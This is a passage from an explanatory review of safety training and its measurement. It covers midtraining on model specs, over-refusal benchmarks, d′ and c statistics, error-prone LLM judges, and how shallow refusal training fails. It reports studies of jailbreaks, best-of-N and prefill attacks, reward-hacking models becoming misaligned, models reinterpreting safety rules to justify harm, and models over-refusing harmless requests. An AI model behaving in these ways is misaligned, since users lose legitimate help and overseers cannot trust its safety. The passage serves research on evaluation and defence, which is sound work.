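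An even smaller dataset worked just as well. It contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant never has to act on its own. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as training on a set of test-like scenarios about 28 times as large. Because the conversations looked quite unlike the tests, the model is unlikely to have simply memorised what the tests look like.

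Claude wrote the advice, then revised each reply using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped the revision, the misconduct rate after training was 19%, close to the rate before training. The quality of the replies mattered far more than the choice of topic.

These experiments don't measure over-refusal, but they are consistent with Kim and Kim's finding that models trained on refusals containing only reasons refuse fewer harmless questions than models trained on refusals with a stock opening. In both cases, the model learned more from an explanation than from the decision alone.

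Good training examples can still teach a bad habit if too many of them follow the same pattern. In *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers adapted Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved the model's results on all four of their alignment tests. In an early attempt, however, many of the examples showed the assistant asking for clarification of vague requests, and the model began to do so even when asked "What is 1+1?". A judge checking the examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject any, because each was reasonable. The researchers now have a language model read batches of examples together and look for overused patterns.

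### Teaching the policy before fine-tuning

*Model spec midtraining* gives a model the reasons for its intended behavior before it sees any example conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a *model spec*, a written description of how the model should behave. They did this after the initial training on general text and before fine-tuning.

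In a small experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had previously been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The conversations fitted both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured affordable art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political views.

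The researchers then ran misconduct tests similar to Anthropic's on two models with 32 billion parameters. The middle row of the table shows results for the supervised stage of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Qwen2.5: misconduct | Qwen3: misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Before these methods | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The advantage may shrink as fine-tuning data grows. When the researchers used up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct with chains of thought alone.

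The wording of the spec also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a spec that only listed five rules with one that also explained them and another that added detailed subrules. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a few contradictory examples can undo the effect of training a model on documents about its rules. The researchers invented a task in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter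 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The model was less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of examples fitted either approach, so every example that distinguished between them favoured the cheaper crew. This resembles a safety dataset in which workers have mislabelled all the borderline prompts and nothing else. Teaching a model the policy beforehand seems to offer little protection against such errors.

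Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples covering five of the charter's clauses and tested them on the other two, which appeared only in the documents. Midtraining on the charter raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers ran most settings only once and expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones used here.

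In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) report a similar gap between models' statements and their behaviour. They trained models on documents that presented *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in a reward, as acceptable, so that models that later learned to hack rewards would not become misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned. Telling them during the later training that hacking was acceptable prevented this.

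### Consistency, cost and shared errors

AI judges can label far more pairs than a developer could afford to have people read. Like rule-based rewards, they are easy to update when the policy changes. Their consistency also helps where human labels are noisy.

But because a judge is consistent, asking it the same question five times mostly produces the same answer, so a majority vote adds little. Lyu and Rahmani cite a 2026 evaluation of two judges in commercial use whose scores barely changed between repeated runs, with reliability above 0.95, although both were severely biased towards answers in a particular position.

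A judge can also repeat a mistake so consistently that it reverses what the model learns. In the earlier example, the reward model preferred refusals only once workers who disliked the word "kill" had flipped about half the labels favouring compliance. A judge that misreads the word could flip nearly all of them. Consistent errors are easier to find, though. If a judge gets every question about stopping programs wrong, a person who checks five of them will notice, and one change to the instructions may fix the rest. Five checks would probably miss an error that affects 5% of labels at random.

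Errors in an AI judge's labels are much harder to notice when the same judge is used for evaluation. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe and the judge detects only a fifth of those, giving a measured rate of 2%. If training removes the answers the judge can detect but makes the other unsafe answers more common, the measured rate could fall to zero while the true rate rises to 12%.

Using a different model for evaluation helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the policy is wrong or omits an important case, every judge that follows it will repeat the error. Finding such errors requires people who judge the answers without the policy, as OpenAI's reviewers did. Their verdicts also reflect their own values, so when they disagree with the judge, someone has to decide whether to change the policy.

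## Measuring refusals and harmful answers together

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful prompts, much as the over-refusing OpenAI model got a perfect safety score. A test of only harmless prompts can't show whether a model also answers harmful ones. In Röttger and colleagues' 2023 XSTest evaluation, one version of Mistral 7B refused fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts, even counting partial refusals, but fully answered 64% of the harmful ones.

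Testers need both kinds of prompt, a way to compare two models when one refuses more prompts of each kind, and a reliable way to identify refusals and harmful replies.

### How the main tests contrast prompts

XSTest has ten types of harmless prompt, with 25 prompts of each. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Another places violence in a game or a film. Most of these prompts have a matching harmful prompt, so a model can't do well on both kinds just by reacting to a word such as "kill".

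The prompts are short English questions with no earlier conversation. Röttger and colleagues included the harmful prompts mainly as a check on the harmless results, and they warn that a good score doesn't prove general strength. The test has also become easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of the harmless prompts properly.

Cui and colleagues wanted a larger and harder test, so they used language models to write it. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and turned each one into five prompts meant to sound dangerous but be safe. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If the vote went against a prompt, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt still counted as safe if the three models judged the answer harmless.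 This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts is used to detect models that answer everything, but these have no matching harmless prompts, so a model might partly tell the two sets apart by topic or style.

Cui and colleagues chose about 1,000 of the harmless prompts as a hard subset because several leading models had refused them. Refusal rates on this subset are therefore a poor guide to how often a model refuses ordinary users. The selection probably also concentrates labelling errors, because models have good reason to refuse harmful prompts that were wrongly accepted as harmless. The researchers estimate that about 1.8% of the accepted prompts are really harmful. If the selection picked 1% of the truly harmless prompts and 10% of the wrongly accepted ones, about 15% of the hard subset would be harmful, and correctly refusing those prompts would count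 as over-refusal.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built two more test sets. XSB extends the design of XSTest to 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts. MS-XSB tests longer conversations in 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. Every prompt is harmless within its scenario, though many would be harmful elsewhere. In one scenario, set in a civilisation with magical powers, the user asks how to suffocate someone silently by manipulating the air. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the prompts in the first five turns, but only 56% over all 20 turns.

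MS-XSB has no harmful prompts for contrast, so a model that never refuses gets a perfect score. The fall in compliance may come partly from the test's design. The researchers gave the model the scenario only at the first turn. At later turns, they gave it the new prompt and up to four of its own previous replies. A model that refuses to explain suffocation at turn 12 may no longer have a sign that the setting is magical. Röttger and colleagues say that a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse some violent requests set in fiction, because people use fictional settings to get around safety training.

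### Separating discrimination from threshold

Suppose safety training raises a model's refusal rate from 70% to 90% on harmful prompts and from 5% to 19% on harmless ones. The model may have become better at telling the two apart, or just more inclined to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides a way to distinguish these explanations.

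The theory treats the model as if it gave every request a hidden danger score and refused whenever the score passed a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and those of harmful requests follow a second curve of the same width, centred on a higher score. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

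H is the share of harmful prompts refused and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. The threshold is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A lower c means that the model refuses more readily, and at 0 the threshold lies halfway between the two centres.

| Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
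|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 19% | 2.16 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |

The first and second rows differ only in the threshold. In the third row, the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its c is also lower than in the first row, although it refuses no more harmless prompts, because c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two centres, and that midpoint has moved.

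The same arithmetic helps interpret some results described earlier. GPT-2's d′ on XSTest was 0.71 whether or not Chehbouni and colleagues removed identity terms from its training data, so across the whole test, removing them only made the model less ready to refuse. Llama 3.1's d′, however, rose from 1.77 to 2.49 when Kim and Kim replaced the usual stock statement and reasons in refusals with reasons that name the request.

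A model can also refuse more harmful prompts than another but be worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. On XSB, Qwen2-VL refused 91% of the harmful prompts and DeepSeek-R1 refused 81%. But Qwen2-VL also refused 27% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 refused only 4%, so Qwen2-VL had a lower d′ (1.93, compared with 2.65 for DeepSeek-R1).

### What d′ assumes

These figures are reliable only if the danger scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts are 1.5 times as spread out as those of harmless ones. A model that refuses 70% of harmful and 5% of harmless prompts has a calculated d′ of 2.17. Lowering its threshold until it refuses 19% of harmless prompts makes it refuse 85% of harmful ones, and its calculated d′ drops to 1.91 although its ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. Small differences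 in d′ between models with very different thresholds are therefore weak evidence that one model tells harmful from harmless prompts better than another.

A refusal rate of 0 or 1 causes a problem because z is infinite at both values. The usual fix adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. With XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything then gets a d′ of about zero, as it should. But the fix makes the highest possible score depend on the size of the test. A perfect model scores 5.69 on all of XSTest and only 3.57 on a sample of 8 harmful and 20 harmless prompts. The difficulty of the prompts also affects d′, so comparing d′ across test sets is risky.

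### System prompts mostly move the threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to the refusals of 13 models. They kept the users' requests the same and varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The 72 system prompts ranged from vague to detailed and emphasised eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification.

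All 13 models were more inclined to refuse when the system prompt told them to put refusal first (average c of 0.30) than when it told them to answer directly (0.55). More detailed instructions also made models more inclined to refuse, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed close to 2.4. The priority named in the system prompt also affected d′, but less strongly and in different directions for different models.

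The average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But to save money, the researchers tested Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 28 to 30 requests each, and the open models on 850, so the figures don't support a ranking. When they compared all the models on the same 28 requests, system prompts again affected the threshold more than they affected discrimination.

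Gupta and Tanwisuth counted everything except an outright refusal as a non-refusal, so a model that answers a harmful request with safe advice appears to have missed the danger. This penalises the redirection that OpenAI's safe-completions method teaches. A small Llama model classified the replies without seeing the requests. It labelled about a third of the replies as asking for clarification, which seems high. One person checked 105 of the frontier models' replies and agreed with the final labels on 69%. Most of the disagreements involved safe help.

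Older data also contain an exception. When Röttger and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a system prompt about safety, full and partial refusals rose from 36% to 96.5% of harmful prompts and from 1.6% to 18.8% of harmless ones, which raises d′ from 1.79 to 2.70. A system prompt may help more when a model has had little safety training, but the 1.79 is uncertain because the model refused only four harmless prompts without the system prompt.

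*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) applies the same measures to models' predictions of their own refusals. Few studies of safety fine-tuning report d′, although calculating it requires only the two refusal rates.

### Whether models that refuse more are safer

Studies that compare many models disagree about whether safer models also over-refuse more. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Across successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals of the hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

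Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and unsafe answers to harmful prompts. They collected more than 7.1 million pairs of prompts and replies by running 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench, XSTest and two sets of text about demographic groups, ToxiGen and BOLD. Two judge models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives some of the OR-Bench results, as graded by the Llama judge.

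| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, a model built for Hindi, shows that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety, and Qwen2.5 shows that a model can do well on both refusals and harmful answers.

Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model that responds to a harmful prompt with safe advice therefore scores poorly in the first study but well in the second. The two studies also tested different models, and the 2026 audit included no proprietary ones.

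Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are effectively independent, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The sample size for the correlation is 21 models, however many replies each one wrote, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. A developer also can't use the correlation to predict what will happen when one model's threshold changes. If all the models had the same d′ and different thresholds, those that refused more harmless prompts would give fewer harmful answers. If they differed only in d′, those with a lower d′ would make more of both errors. A mixture of these patterns can produce a correlation near zero, even if lowering any single model's threshold still reduces one error and increases the other.

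Averages also hide differences between groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of the harmful prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% of harmful prompts overall.

### Keywords, judges and people as refusal detectors

All these rates depend on a person or a program recognising refusals. The simplest method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues compared this method with labels from GPT-4 and from human annotators who read every reply. The annotators agreed with one another on 94% to 98% of replies.

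| Model and prompts | People: full + partial refusals | Keywords | GPT-4: full + partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt, harmless | 38% + 22% | 48% | 30% + 6% |
| GPT-4, harmless | 6% + 2% | 13% | 6% + 0% |
| Mistral, harmful | 24% + 13% | 8% | 27% + 1% |
| Mistral with a safety prompt, harmful | 88% + 9% | 67% | 68% + 1% |

Keyword matching overstated GPT-4's refusals and understated Mistral's, so the errors don't cancel out in a comparison of the two models. For example, it counted a reply that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. GPT-4 as a judge missed most partial refusals and declined to classify 11 of Mistral's most dangerous answers. All three methods still ranked the models in much the same order.

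Phrase lists work better when they match the wording of the models under test. Cui and colleagues found that keyword matching and GPT-4 differed by only 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points on samples from two models. But some lists are too broad. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses one that includes "legally", "illegal" and "creativity", so a helpful answer about how to record a phone call legally would count as a refusal.

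Judges now seem fairly dependable for measuring refusals. In the 2026 audit, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99 across models and test sets. A scale can capture more than a yes-or-no label. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* includes a judge prompt that grades refusals from 1 to 5, where 2 is a hedged or partial reply and 5 is a reply that refuses even safe, related requests.

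Even a modest error rate in detecting refusals can lower d′ substantially. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, but the detector misclassifies a random 10% of replies. The measured refusal rates are then 82% and 14%, and d′ falls from 2.93 to 2.00.

### Why harmful answers are harder to judge

Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes more judgement than spotting a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed much less about harm, with a correlation of 0.36. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11% of harmful prompts according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The disagreements mostly involved answers with disclaimers or indirect help. The disagreement also weakens the audit's main result, because measurement errors in one quantity tend to pull its correlation with another towards zero.

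In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judges on replies from GPT-4o mini. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was a refusal, was safe and gave enough warnings. For 56 English prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects, agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.90 on refusal and 0.60 on safety. For 300 prompts that asked for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or for automated decisions about people, agreement on safety was −0.04.

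Raw agreement is almost useless when one label dominates. The judges' 74% agreement on the safety of the advice sounds much better than −0.04, but two judges who each label a random 85% of replies "safe" will agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²).

Some of the disagreement arose because the judges were in effect applying different policies, as people often do when they label harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels for comparison, so their results can't show which judge was right.

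### When attacks meet judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people in a harder setting, where attackers try to break a model's safety training. The researchers used five attack methods on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the resulting answers. They then tested four safety judges developed by other groups. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Moving the cut-off between "safe" and "harmful" didn't fix this. One judge's ability to rank Llama's harmful answers above its harmless ones ranged from slightly worse than guessing to modestly better, depending on the attack.

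That result applies only to answers that are difficult to judge. A fifth judge had first screened all the answers, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful, so plain refusals were mostly absent. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, about 22%. If 95% of a model's replies are obvious refusals that a judge always classifies correctly, and it classifies 54% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is almost 98%. It would still measure attack success poorly, because that depends on the difficult 5%.

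Part of the gap may also come from different definitions of harm. The human labellers marked an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. A judge that counted only working instructions as harmful would be less accurate when measured against these labels.

Attackers can benefit from a judge's mistakes without intending to. Best-of-N attacks try many slightly altered versions of a prompt, sometimes up to 10,000, and count as successful if the judge flags any reply as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, it will flag at least one in 63% of runs of 1,000 safe replies, and in practically every run of 10,000. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack appeared the most successful but was the least successful after the researchers adjusted for false alarms. They suggest collecting several flagged replies to each prompt before counting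 an attack as successful.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, because they make the same mistakes. When every other judge was wrong about an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too. The researchers also provide a subset of 41 harmful tasks on which the judges are right 70% of the time. This subset makes evaluation more consistent, but it could miss subtle harms because it is restricted to those that judges recognise.

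### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, algebra gives the true rate of harmful answers. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged answers are a mixture of true and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

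Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 40% of a model's answers as harmful. The true rate of harmful answers is (0.4 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1), or 20%. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are harmful and the judge flags 160 of them. It also flags 240 of the 800 safe ones, for a total of 400 flagged answers.

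The division magnifies random error. For this judge the denominator is 0.5, so an error of 3 points in the observed rate becomes 6 points in the corrected one. A judge that is right 54% of the time on a balanced sample has a denominator of 0.08, so the same 3-point error becomes 37.5 points. At chance level the denominator is zero, and no correction is possible.

A more serious problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose further training changes the model's style but leaves 20% of its answers harmful. The judge wrongly flags fewer harmless answers in the new style, so its specificity rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and it flags 32% of all answers instead of 40%. A tester who still corrects with the old specificity would report that harmful answers fell from 20% to 4%. This false drop of 16 points is twice the 8-point drop in the uncorrected rate.

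Safety fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so a judge's error rates on the original model may not apply to the fine-tuned one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one judge's accuracy varied with both the model and the attack. On direct requests, it correctly judged 45% of the difficult answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B.

A safer method is to have people label random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged answers from each model. In the example with 1,000 answers, they would find that about 40% of the 400 flagged answers and about 6.7% of the 600 unflagged ones were harmful. Weighting these rates by group size gives 16% plus 4%, or 20%. This method does not require the judge's errors to stay the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead multiplies the observed rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This corrects for false alarms but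 not for harmful answers the judge missed, because nobody labelled those.

If people have to label several hundred answers from each model anyway, those labels alone may be enough to estimate how often it refuses or gives harmful answers. With a random sample of 400 answers, an estimated rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

### The minimum for reporting a safety gain

A developer who reports that training has made a model safer should give at least the following, for the model before and after training:

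- The number of full refusals, partial refusals and other answers, separately for harmless and harmful prompts, with the policy that determined which prompts were which.
- The number of harmful answers, graded separately from refusals, so that safe advice doesn't count as a failure and a useless reply doesn't count as a refusal.
- d′ and c, or the rate of harmful answers at the same rate of over-refusal.
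- The system prompt and, for attacks, the number of attempts allowed per prompt.
- The judge's instructions and its error rates against human labels, measured on both flagged and unflagged answers from each model.
- Results by topic, by demographic group and by type of attack, where there are enough prompts.

The model should be tested before and after training on the same prompts, none of which were used in training. This comparison does not measure how well the gain carries over to other kinds of prompt.

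The report should also estimate how much chance could affect the results. Suppose training eliminates 20 refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts but introduces 10 new ones. Over-refusal drops by 4 percentage points, but if each of those 30 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much of the difference is due to chance variation between training runs.

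Publishing counts as well as percentages lets readers catch mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas report an over-refusal rate of 4.22% for Llama 3 8B on XSTest, which has 450 prompts, 250 of them harmless. No whole number of refusals out of 250 gives that rate, but 19 out of 450 does. Their other over-refusal rates on XSTest fit the same pattern. If they divided by 450 instead of 250, the model's over-refusal rate was 7.6%.

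## Tests of whether safety training changed more than the surface

A fine-tuned model may do well on a safety test because it has become safer in general, or because the test resembles its training data. *Surface compliance* is behaviour that looks safe on the inputs and measures used in training but not on others. To detect it, testers change something that training held constant, such as the form of the requests, the start of the reply, or whether the model can take actions or only write text.

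### Requests in unfamiliar forms

The simplest test is to make harmful requests in forms that the training data didn't contain, such as a role-play. Disguising a question about murder should make little difference if the model has learned not to help with murder. But if it has only learned to react to the usual wording, attacks should succeed more often as the requests become less familiar.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on answers and refusals, the second added written reasoning before each safety decision, and the third was ORPO, a preference method similar to DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model. They tested each version on StrongREJECT, which includes direct harmful requests and requests disguised in six ways, and on 2,000 adversarial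 prompts from WildJailbreak, chosen to differ from the training data. The table shows results for two of the models.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 66% | 56% | 6% |
| | Supervised | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| | With reasoning | 7% | 45% | 43% |
| | ORPO | 1% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 72% | 59% | 0% |
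| | Supervised | 31% | 44% | 36% |
| | With reasoning | 8% | 39% | 1% |
| | ORPO | 0% | 3% | 32% |

Adding reasoning to Llama's training cut attack success from 34% to 7% on StrongREJECT but only from 48% to 45% on WildJailbreak. A developer who tested only on StrongREJECT would greatly overestimate the improvement.

ORPO did best on both sets of attacks, but a larger amount of safety data may explain part of its lead. The first two methods were trained on 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails.

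A low attack success rate shows resistance only to the attacks that testers tried. It can also result from a model refusing more readily in general. For example, ORPO raised Llama's refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 34%. A better control would put harmless requests into the same unusual forms as the attacks.

### How far into the reply the change reaches

Safety training may change little more than the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

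Starting a model's reply with a refusal makes a harmful answer much less likely, even without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. That fell to 16% when the researchers began its reply with "I cannot", and to 2% when they began it with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore make the model look safe just by making those openings more likely.

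To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions at each token of a harmful answer. Write y₍<k₎ for the part of the answer before position k, π for the chat model and π_b for the base model. The *per-token KL divergence* is

KL at position k = Σ π(v | x, y₍<k₎) log( π(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_b(v | x, y₍<k₎) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. It measures how differently the two models would continue from the same point. Suppose that at the first position the base model refuses with probability 0.2 and helps with probability 0.8, while the chat model refuses with probability 0.95. The divergence is 1.34. If ten words into the murder instructions the base model would stop with probability 0.5 and the chat model with probability 0.55, the divergence there is only 0.005.

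A model that has learned to avoid harmful content should still differ from its base version well into a harmful answer. But the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma differed from their base versions much more at the first few tokens than later. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the Llama chat model produced harmful content 42% of the time, and this rose to 57% when it was given the first forty.

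The divergence doesn't show whether a change made the model safer. It is 0.37 whether the model moves from even odds to a 90% chance of refusing or to a 90% chance of helping, so the behavioural test is also needed.

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to a gap in the training data. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a murder and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful openings for the reward to penalise. So even if every label is correct, no example shows the model what to do after a harmful opening.

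Their remedy was to add *safety recovery examples*, in which a refusal r follows the first k tokens of a harmful answer h. The loss was

loss = −α log π(r | x, h₍≤k₎) − (1 − α) log π(y′ | x′)

with α at 0.2. In half of the cases k was 0, an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was between 1 and 100. The second term trained the model to keep its original answers y′ to ordinary instructions x′. With only 256 harmful examples, the attack success rates changed as follows.

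| Test | Original chat model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from the 5th token of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Continuing from the 40th token | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for sampling replies | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two tests closely resemble the new training examples, so a narrow change could explain those results. The last two don't, which makes them better evidence of a general improvement. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

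Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that the training signal is strongest early in the reply and fades later, so the model never finishes learning at the later positions. The loss suggests how this could happen, because the push on a token's score is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. Once the reply has begun with "I cannot", the next word may already have a probability of 0.9, so the push is only 0.1.

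Bach and colleagues find undertrained parts of replies by using *base-favoured tokens*, which show where the base model's preferences persist. Extra penalties and guidance from a teacher model at those points made attacks on Llama and Qwen models much less successful. Both explanations may be right, but one implies that training needs new kinds of examples, and the other that it needs to be stronger on the later parts of replies.

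### Whether safety survives further training

Customers often fine-tune chat models for their own purposes. Safety training should survive fine-tuning on harmless data if it changed the model deeply, but may not if it only taught superficial refusals.

When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it instead to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on maths problems raised it to only 3.3%. Gemma's rate hardly changed on any of the three tasks, so the damage depends on both the model and the task.

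To test whether changes to the first few tokens caused the damage, they restricted how far those tokens could move. Their method multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

weight = 2σ( β_t log( π_a(y_t | x, y₍<t₎) / π(y_t | x, y₍<t₎) ) )

where π_a is the original chat model and π is the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the new model makes the token more likely than the original did. When a token's probability has doubled, the weight is 0.4 with β_t at 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens. With β_t at 0.1, the value after the fifth token, it is still 0.97.

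With this restriction, summary training raised harmful answers to only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good as without it. This is causal evidence that much of the lost safety depended on the opening of the reply.

Models with nearly the same safety score can also differ in how well their safety holds up under further training. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compared two versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, one of which had earlier been exposed to harmful material. Their attack success rates were 0.2% and 0.4% at first. After both were trained on 200 harmful examples, the rates rose to 18.5% for the version without the earlier exposure and 25.4% for the one with it.

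If a model loses its safe behaviour after deliberately harmful training, that is weaker evidence that safety training changed only the surface, because enough training can remove almost any behaviour. It would help to compare how quickly the model loses its safe behaviour with how quickly it loses something else it learned in fine-tuning, such as a preferred answer format.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

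Researchers can also examine the *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Averaging the hidden states h for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones gives a *direction*:

r = average h(harmful prompts) − average h(harmless prompts)

Adding a multiple of this direction while the model runs, called *steering*, can change what the model does. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the chat models they studied.

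Such a direction could represent danger or only the act of refusing. If safety training had taught a model to refuse requests because they are dangerous, its internal signals for danger and refusal should rise and fall together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two signals often vary separately.

One study examined how models internally represent requests at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At the first position, the representations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then wrongly refused or complied. At the second, they grouped by whether the model refused. A model could therefore represent a harmless question about Python as harmless at one token and be about to refuse it a few tokens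 later.

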